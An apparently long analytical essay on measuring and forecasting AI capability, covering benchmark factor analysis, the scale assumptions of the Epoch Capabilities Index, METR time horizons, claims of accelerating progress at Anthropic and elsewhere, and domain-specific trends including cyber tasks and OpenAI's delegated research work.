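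Krakauer reports that the share of variance in four tests explained by the first component fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80% among those from the following six months, and to 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the last group contained only four models, and random numbers for four models and four tests would give a share of about 60% on average, so the fall is only weak evidence of a real change.

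The result can also depend on what counts as a separate model. When Zhu counted each base model once, instead of once for every reasoning setting, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 75% to 90%. Similar tests also seem to produce a stronger factor than varied ones, given the 95% for cybersecurity and the 50% for Epoch AI's mixture.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a theoretical paper on benchmark coverage, points out that the number of factors in a table of scores is only a lower limit on the number of abilities, because the analysis can't detect an ability that none of the tests measure or on which the models barely differ. If every current model scores zero on some skill, that skill contributes no variance and can't appear as a second factor, so a forecaster could miss it even if it is the one thing that keeps AI from doing the job.

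The common factor also describes AI models, not people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared how hard questions are for language models with several measures of how hard they are for humans. The correlations were weak on a set of school science questions and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro. *RIDE* (2025) found a closer match in contest mathematics, where human difficulty ratings correlated at −0.52 with the models' accuracy. The relationship is even stronger for METR's tasks, perhaps because they vary widely in length, while the questions in one exam are fairly similar.

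No single point on an AI index corresponds to human ability, because people and models find different things hard. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, models failed almost completely at games that people could finish, although models could already solve some FrontierMath problems that few people could attempt. A forecaster who sets the threshold at "human level" therefore has to specify which tests that level refers to.

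None of this settles whether the common factor comes from one underlying ability or from companies working on every field at once. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, and notes that benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. So is companies' spending on practice environments for particular industries, though training for one industry might also help with others.

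One way to tell the two possibilities apart would be to find an unusual task that no developer had trained for and see whether the general factor predicted the results. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

### Ranking models and filling in missing scores

Many uses of a capability index don't depend on the cause of the common factor. Someone who wants to know which of two models is generally stronger, or roughly how a model would do on a test it hasn't taken, needs only the correlation between test scores.

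The exact formula hardly matters for ranking models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a general trait from models' answers to individual questions and compared the resulting ranking with one based on average scores. The rank correlation was 0.958, and the two rankings shared 19 of their top 20 models. But both methods reduce the same answers to one number, so their agreement doesn't show that one number captures everything about a model's capability.

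Predicting scores that the analysis hasn't seen is a harder test. Zhu withheld each of four benchmarks of paid or practical work in turn and predicted the results from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%. That gain was small but statistically clear, though it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Ruan and colleagues used only ordinary benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. They needed more than one component, and programming ability contributed most to the prediction.

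Zeng and Papailiopoulos went furthest, with a two-factor method that typically predicts a hidden score to within 4.6 points. It also ranks 92% of pairs of models correctly on a given benchmark, allowing for a margin of five points. These predictions are accurate enough to help decide whether an expensive evaluation is worth running, but often not accurate enough to rank the leading models, which may be only a point or two apart.

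They also tested the method on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus five of the new model's own scores. The typical error was 4.8 points, so the relationships between benchmarks had changed little from one release to the next. A forecaster making predictions for 2028 has no such scores, and must first predict the index and then assume that the same relationships will hold through two more years of changes in what companies train their models to do.

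## Checking the units and claims that progress has sped up

A forecaster who extends the ECI to 2028 assumes that a one-point gain near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a one-point gain lower down. Claims that AI progress has sped up depend on this assumption even more, because they compare gains on different parts of the scale. In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that existing measures of AI capability put models roughly in order, but that none is an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts of progress.

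### From a test score to an ability

A score has to reflect what the test measures, which has to reflect what the forecaster cares about. Even if both relationships are only approximate, scores can still rank test-takers. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But they aren't necessarily 50% better, and the gap in ability between them isn't necessarily twice the gap between someone who gets 4 and someone who gets 3.

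Lewis argues that the sizes of differences carry over only when both connections are nearly exact. They are for a sprinter, because a 100-metre time is almost the same thing as how fast someone runs. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as well, and faster players are better on average, but the greatest players don't run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals.

Lewis compares pretraining loss to reaction time, which has exact units and only a weak connection to intelligence. Halving someone's reaction time wouldn't make them twice as intelligent. Like Epoch AI, he compares the ECI to IQ. Psychologists traditionally rank people by their total scores and spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention.

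### The curve that sets the ECI's intervals

The ECI's intervals come from the logistic curve it uses as its link function. The scores themselves don't dictate that curve. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test this year, 88.1% next year and 98.2% the year after. Here are the gains in capability under four S-shaped curves that statisticians use:

| Curve | First gain | Second gain | Second compared with first |
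|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 2.00 | 2.00 | the same |
| Normal | 1.18 | 0.92 | 22% smaller |
| Lopsided, slow to level off near 100% | 1.70 | 1.94 | 15% larger |
| Lopsided, quick to level off near 100% | 1.12 | 0.64 | 43% smaller |

Depending on the curve, the same three scores describe steady progress, a slowdown or a modest speed-up.

Lewis expects the choice of curve to change the gaps between particular models without changing the broad shape of the ECI's trend. The index combines dozens of tests, and most models have some scores in the middle range, where the curves differ less. When he replaced each model's ECI score with its rank among all the models, scores and ranks correlated at about 0.97. This is only weak reassurance, because ranks are a poor measure of progress. The top rank rises by one if a company releases one much stronger model after six months, but by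 100 if it releases the same improvement as 100 small upgrades.

He is more worried that the fit gives every benchmark the same shape of curve. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, but on all of them a rise from 27% to 50% has to count as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch AI needs this assumption to distinguish models that are improving faster from tests that have become more sensitive to the same improvement.

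A forecaster can drop the assumption of a shared curve and assume only that a more capable model never has a lower expected score. Statisticians call this Mokken scaling. It gives only an ordinal scale, which ranks models but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

Stricter assumptions don't establish that the scale's units are equal steps in ability either. If every test had the same slope, as in the Rasch model, one unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, giving a real interval scale for the odds of answering benchmark questions. Going from 50% to 73% to 88% multiplies the odds by 2.7 each time, but a forecaster still has to ask whether those are equal steps in mathematical ability.

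Education researchers face this problem when they join tests for different ages into a single scale. Children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school, depending on the method used. The researchers have this problem even with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while Epoch AI has a few dozen benchmarks and some 200 models.

All this establishes that the ECI's equal intervals are an assumption, which isn't the same as establishing that they are badly wrong.

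### How the choice of tasks bends a benchmark

Lizka Vaintrob had earlier made a similar argument about individual benchmarks, most of which she regards as grab-bags of tasks. Whoever picks the tasks decides how much each range of ability counts toward the score.

Suppose tasks come in ten levels of difficulty, and the best model masters one more level every year. On a test with ten tasks at each level, its score rises by 10 points a year. On a test with 30 tasks at level 5, 30 at level 6 and five at each of the other levels, its score rises by 5 points a year for four years, by 30 a year for the next two, and then by 5 a year again. A chart of the second test's scores would seem to show progress speeding up sharply and then slowing down.

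Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, which she describes as a set of 300 problems. A 20-point jump means a model has solved 60 more of them. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems. Telling which happened requires looking at the problems.

She doubts that combining benchmarks removes the distortion. Benchmarks resemble one another, so 20 with the same trend may count as only about three independent ones. She worries less about measures whose units mean something outside the test, such as time horizons, an AI agent's profits or the time a worker saves. She would use other scores to rank models and track milestones, but not to extend trend lines. She notes that she has no real background in benchmarking and is a friend of one of the researchers behind the time horizon.

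Some readers disagreed in the replies. One thought that straight trend lines tend to stay straight, even when the axis has been stretched to make them straight, and asked for a counterexample. The record is mixed. The ECI's trend predicted the best score of June 2026 to within two points, but pretraining loss hardly moved for almost three years and then fell sharply.

Another reader suggested treating each benchmark as a set of contests between models and rating the models as chess federations rate players. The ratings would then be easy to interpret, because they would give the chance of one model beating another. But this method ignores the margin of victory, so a model that beat every other model by one point on every test would get an infinite rating.

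A third proposed comparing models with people, arguing that it is enough to know what share of humans a model outperforms on a task that matters. That is a sensible way to track AI's approach to superhuman performance, but percentiles are also ranks, so a model's percentile can't rise any further once it has passed everyone.

### Minutes or doublings

Time horizons have the kind of unit Vaintrob prefers, but progress looks very different when counted in minutes than in doublings. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released less than three months apart and have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes by METR's estimates. (METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, before its March correction.) If minutes measured capability on an interval scale, the 426-minute gain from this minor version update would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

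Measured in doublings, the gain from Opus 4.5's 293 minutes to Opus 4.6's 719 minutes is log₂(719 ÷ 293), or 1.3. Getting from GPT-2's two or three seconds to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes took almost 13 doublings. The choice of unit also changes the forecast. To reach a working month of 160 hours from Opus 4.6, AI would need 21 more gains of 426 minutes, but fewer than three more gains of 1.3 doublings.

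Older models show the same contrast. On METR's original tasks, GPT-3 had a horizon of 0.15 minutes, GPT-4 of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 of 137 minutes. In minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 25 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In doublings, it was slightly smaller, at 4.7 compared with 5.2.

Lewis thinks doublings of the horizon come closer than minutes to what people mean by ability. He found that each gain of six percentage points on METR's full set of tasks corresponds to about one doubling, so steady gains in the score become exponential growth in minutes. He explains this by proposing that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how hard the task is for them. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions find roughly this pattern. On this view, the exponential curve reflects how human working time relates to difficulty, and AI ability may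 have grown linearly.

There is a case for the opposite choice, because employers pay by the hour. If a model that can do two-day jobs is worth twice as much as one that can do one-day jobs, a forecast of economic value should use minutes. Lewis grants that this isn't crazy but doubts that usefulness rises in proportion to the horizon. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies found that AI's effect on software developers' speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

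Counting doublings assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could never fall. The curve was close to straight over most of the range and almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any given length than a model with a 4-minute horizon.

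To check whether the bend was an accident of fitting, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task groups and predicted the results for those groups from the rest. Both versions of their flexible model were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most AI models the difference was too small to be sure of.

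This flat stretch doesn't explain the acceleration that people see in 2024, even though the frontier crossed it between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. METR's formula can't curve to fit the flat stretch, so its published horizons follow a model's performance on the whole set of tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling (R² = 0.996). The flat stretch is a reason to distrust a label such as "15 minutes", but it doesn't change the shape of METR's trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

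### Three claims of acceleration

Three recent claims that progress has sped up use some version of the ECI:

| Whose progress | Measure | Period | Compared with | Speed-up | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of any company | ECI | April 2024 to December 2025 | December 2021 to April 2024 | 1.85× | 1.3–3.1× (90% interval) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's internal version | About two months to April 2026 | The trend before it | Over 4× | Roughly 2–6× (calculated below) |
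| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Anthropic's internal version | Since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9× | 1.5–2.8× (95% interval) |

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI over four years. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% speed-up. The same method applied to METR's horizons gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

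Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used criteria that penalize the extra flexibility. Two lines still scored better than one in about 90% of 2,000 random resamplings on one criterion and about 80% on a stricter one. The date of the break is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the break with a smooth upward curve, so these results don't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

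The early scores are also uncertain. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, has a score of 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. Using that central estimate, the best score rose by about 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, two years later. If GPT-3.5's score were instead 104, the rise would be 11 points a year, and much of the later speed-up would disappear.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) checked four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and predicting later ones. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of maths tests all showed acceleration. In all three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the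 exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI got broadly the same result when it filled in daily values between releases to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools, conditions that companies haven't recently trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

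### Did the tests change instead?

Lewis offers another explanation for the index's faster rise in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new benchmarks measure what the new models are best at, the index will rise faster even if no individual skill is improving faster.

Suppose models gain 10 points a year in reasoning and 2 in everything else. Tests that weight the two equally show a gain of 6 points a year. If test-makers switch to tests of reasoning alone, the measured gain rises to 10 points a year, although models aren't improving any faster at either.

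In the ECI data, Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply. Without the fitting penalty, which pulls all slopes toward zero, the ratio is about 2. If 2 is right and the fit uses 1.5, the fit overstates gaps between models on the new tests by a third relative to gaps on the old ones. That would explain less than half of an 85% speed-up, so the shift toward reasoning is also needed to explain it.

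He sees the same pattern in METR's tasks, which combine very short software actions with longer tasks. The short actions make up the easiest quarter, and the horizon starts to rise faster at about the point where models have mastered them. Long tasks should separate models more sharply, because small improvements at each step compound, as in the 20-step proof. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This is what one would expect if a single slope doesn't fit both kinds of task.

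WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope and no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation. It also fits Epoch AI's, because it tests something that companies hadn't trained for. The maths index is harder for Lewis to explain, since it bends upward even though every test in it is about mathematics. Lewis replies that the index's only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the later ones, and that the index's bend may be smaller than the ECI's. But Epoch AI estimated a separate slope for each question in the index, which should have accounted for some of the difference.

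Ho and colleagues checked their result by dropping random subsets of benchmarks, but this can't settle the matter because the benchmarks that remain shift from older to newer tests just as the full set does. A broad test unchanged since 2022 would be much better evidence, but the best models have saturated most tests of that age. Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive.

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it looks, because both may have the same flaw. Even if the speed-up is real, it may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* considers the case in which horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven. Horizons end up about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend, a one-time gain of two years. A forecaster who treats the faster rate as permanent brings a distant date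 forward by much more than two years.

### Claude Mythos Preview and early 2026

When Anthropic published its internal index in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview stood far above the company's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the jump as more than eight months of progress in two months. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, eight months of progress equals 9.3 points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for leading models extend about 3 points either way, so if the errors in two scores are independent, the gap between them is uncertain by about 4.6 points either way. With errors of that size, the jump could be anywhere from 4 to 12 months of progress. Anthropic's index draws on hundreds of tests and may be more precise.

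A single model above the trend line doesn't establish a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computation than the trend would imply, since leaked material described a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, progress would slow again once computation returned to trend. The paper also considers whether Anthropic had optimized more heavily for its own benchmarks than for public ones. Anthropic credited the gain to human research.

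METR's time horizon measurements couldn't confirm the jump because they became unreliable above 16 hours, only 0.4 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's horizon. But the same analysis implies that if the 80% horizon sped up as much as the index, it would be doubling every one to two months. In November, METR's new, harder tasks gave a doubling time of 3.6 months for the 50% horizon, about the same as its earlier estimates for the period since 2024. The tasks and success rate differ, so this doesn't cleanly refute a speedup, but the time horizon data show no sign of a second acceleration.

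Money has natural units, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people already know why they care about them. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in that quarter.

Even so, the growth of total revenue can speed up when no company's growth does. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue each year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year once it earned most of the industry's revenue and could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI.

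### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent speed-up comes from a single company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The assessment includes the 1.9-fold figure from Anthropic's index, but the researchers also judged overall that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

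METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that using AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR considers that number very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

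Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know exactly how much.

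The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and adding newer models raised it to 1.9-fold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after, could fit the released models alone, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule that out.

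METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, factors other than AI contributed to it, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may instead have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

Slow early progress looks like a real concern when we compare Anthropic with the whole frontier on Epoch AI's public index. The table uses its scores for early 2024 and autumn 2025, along with the score of 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026:

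| | Early 2024 | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 126.6 (Claude 3 Opus) | 146.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 162.5 (Fable 5) | 12.5 | about 23 |
| Best model of any company | 126.6 (Claude 3 Opus) | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 162.5 (Fable 5) | 15 | about 18 |

Anthropic's progress on this index sped up by a factor of about 1.8, close to METR's figure of 1.9, but the frontier as a whole sped up by only about 1.2, so much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. The factor of 1.2 could easily be noise, because the slopes are measured between pairs of models and the last score comes from a later version of the index. The data also end before the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. Still, a forecaster shouldn't apply METR's figure to the whole industry.

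### Comparing dates instead of points

A change of scale that preserves the order of scores doesn't affect which model is ahead or when a model first reached a given level. Some claims about speed depend only on those facts.

In December 2024 the reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 on the ECI. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later and which doesn't reason at length, scored 137.2. GPT-4.5 would rank below o1 on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, so the jump that came with reasoning models doesn't depend on the ECI's units, but the faster pace after April 2024 does. If points above the level of that month represented 54% as much progress as points below it, Epoch AI's two lines would become one straight line. METR's 1.9-fold speed-up would also vanish if later points on Anthropic's index represented 53% as much progress as earlier ones. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's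 earlier models on any scale that keeps the order, but the "eight months" figure comes from extending a line in the index's own units.

Anthropic still gained on its competitors when its progress is measured by how long the frontier took to make the same progress. Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, was roughly level with o3, which OpenAI had released in April. By June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was in the lead. In less than nine months, Anthropic had made progress that took the frontier 14 months. Over the previous 19 months, from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, it had made progress that took the frontier less than 14 months. Errors in the scores can still change the size of this speed-up. If Sonnet 4.5's true score were three points higher, it would have been less than two months behind the frontier, and Anthropic would still have sped up, but by much less.

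## Breaking the trend down by kind of work

The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. To find out, a forecaster has to fit a separate trend to each kind of work. AI's ability and its rate of improvement can both differ between kinds of work, and a chart of one year's scores shows only the differences in ability.

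### Level and speed

A steady trend in time horizons needs only two numbers, the current horizon and the doubling time. Here are three invented kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Doubling time | Horizon now | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 months | 100 minutes | 107 hours | 6,827 hours |
| B | 4 months | 1 minute | 64 minutes | 68 hours |
| C | 20 months | 100 minutes | 3.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

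AI improves at the same rate in A and B, but its horizon in B is always a hundred times shorter. That gap is 6.6 doublings, so AI can do in B what it could do in A about 27 months earlier. C starts out equal to A but improves at a fifth of the speed, and B overtakes it after 33 months. B has the shortest horizon today, but in four years C would be what limits AI's ability to do a job requiring all three.

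### Nine benchmarks in one unit

In July 2025 METR tried to break the trend down by kind of work using real data. It had measured its software horizon by timing people on individual tasks, which would have been slow and expensive to repeat for every field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* instead used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some evidence of how long the tasks take people.

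Some of that evidence was thin. The AIME is a three-hour mathematics exam with 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For another mathematics test, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself with an app he built. METR also increased the times for tasks that people often fail. People completed 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, so METR divided the task times by 0.72, which made each one 38% longer.

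Most leaderboards publish one percentage per model, and one percentage can't determine both a horizon and the slope of the curve around it. When METR had nothing better, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. The assumption matters more at some scores than at others, as a made-up benchmark with equal numbers of 2-minute, 8-minute and 32-minute tasks shows:

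| Overall score | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 62% | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 153 minutes | 58 minutes |

At 90%, a wrong guess about the slope changes the horizon by a factor of 2.7, and the longer estimate is almost five times the length of the longest task. METR had this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with a steep slope, where the shortcut greatly exaggerated the lead of the model o4-mini. On METR's own tasks, where it could check the shortcut against the full method, the two usually agreed to within 25% and always differed by less than a factor of two.

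| Kind of work | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not on the same method | About 20 months |

The software trend was therefore nothing unusual among tests of thinking and coding. Computer use resembled B in the invented example, since its horizon was a minute or two but was growing about as fast as the others, which put it roughly two years behind. Self-driving resembled C. (For Tesla, METR worked from how long the cars went between failures, a measure that engineers already use.)

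None of these rates is precise. *Cross-domain time horizon*, an early version of the comparison, estimated that AI time horizons had grown 50-fold in a year on maths contests and sixfold in three years for Tesla's self-driving, which means doubling times of about 2 and 14 months. Better data lengthened both by roughly 40% in the finished version, to about 3 and 20 months, but maths contests still improved faster. One reader of the early version objected that Tesla isn't the leader in self-driving and that a frontier trend should use Waymo. METR replied that Waymo published data on crashes and injuries but not on how often a human had to take over.

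### Videos, where length hardly matters

Converting scores to minutes makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main comparison if doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models.

Questions about videos failed this check. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the benchmark has no video longer than an hour. METR tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect by running GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which people had marked the segments needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect.

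METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps than one about a short video. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer. A METR researcher found that one question about a video of at least half an hour took about three minutes with a searchable transcript. For such tests, METR advises reporting the percentage score and not a time horizon. This seems right, because a 1,000-minute horizon would look like evidence of sustained work when it only shows that video length was the wrong variable to use.

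### Computer use since then

The early version's first guess was that models were so far behind on computer use because they could take in a lot of information but couldn't act coherently. A reader instead blamed poor vision and clumsy use of the mouse, and OSWorld did find inaccurate clicks in 75% of the failures it examined. But models were about as far behind on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

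OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and takes about 75 minutes. The 72.6% doesn't show that the gap with people has closed, because their 72% was on the original OSWorld, a different version of the test. The 40 minutes is the model's time, not a person's, so it can't serve as a time horizon. Computer use has clearly improved since METR's comparison, but these figures can't show whether it is still two years behind, because they don't include how long people need for the new tasks.

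### Cyber horizons

Researchers have tracked computer security more consistently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for instance by working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success and allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

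In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This raised the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

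How far above is unclear, because the test was nearly too easy to measure the two models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Without that limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI says it can't tell whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

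A study by the safety research firm Lyptus used METR's method with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, so the choice of starting year changes the estimate about as much as AISI's revision did. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about three hours. METR estimated 12 hours for the same model on software, which is two doublings longer.

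Some of those two doublings must come from the testing conditions, since Lyptus allowed two million tokens, whereas METR gives its models enough computation that more would hardly help. The doubling times are easier to compare. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% software horizon doubled every 4.2 months, over roughly the same period in which AISI's own cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Given the error in both figures, the two rates are practically the same.

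Even within security, how a model compares with others can depend on the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the narrow tasks. On AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must attack over many steps, it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A forecaster estimating how far open-weight models lag has to decide which kind of task matters.

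### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's report on its agents' research work, the source of the success rates by task length in an earlier section, also splits the results by type of task. OpenAI calls the pattern a jagged frontier, meaning that AI ability is uneven across tasks compared with human ability. The table adds figures from iXBT and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are particular jobs, so they may overlap.

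| Work given to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems, which run finished models | 25% |

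If all these jobs were equally long and METR's typical slope of 0.6 applied, the gap between 25% and 79% would equal a 16-fold difference in time horizon. But the jobs probably differ in length: checking on a training run may take minutes, and rewriting part of an inference system may take days. If so, length explains some of the difference between types.

OpenAI also warns that the tasks themselves may have changed, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on inference jobs. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the work to three-fifths, with inference making up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% even though no agent has improved. The success rate can also understate progress if researchers come to trust an agent and give it harder problems. Splitting the results by task length removes only part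 of this effect, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

The researchers' accounts suggest that the agents' judgement is lagging. They told OpenAI that agents are weak at planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to fix. Yet 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The agents' contribution to ideas also varied by area. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people.

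### Tests of judgement

METR's update of November 2026 includes tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports, citing *MIT Technology Review*. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

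These results give a rough estimate of how well current models design evaluations, but they don't show how fast models are improving. If last year's models would also have produced no useful evaluations, the score has stayed at zero, but the designs may have improved from hopeless to nearly usable. It would help to grade the designs on a scale with more steps than "useful" and "not useful", and to know what share of human designs the same judges would accept.

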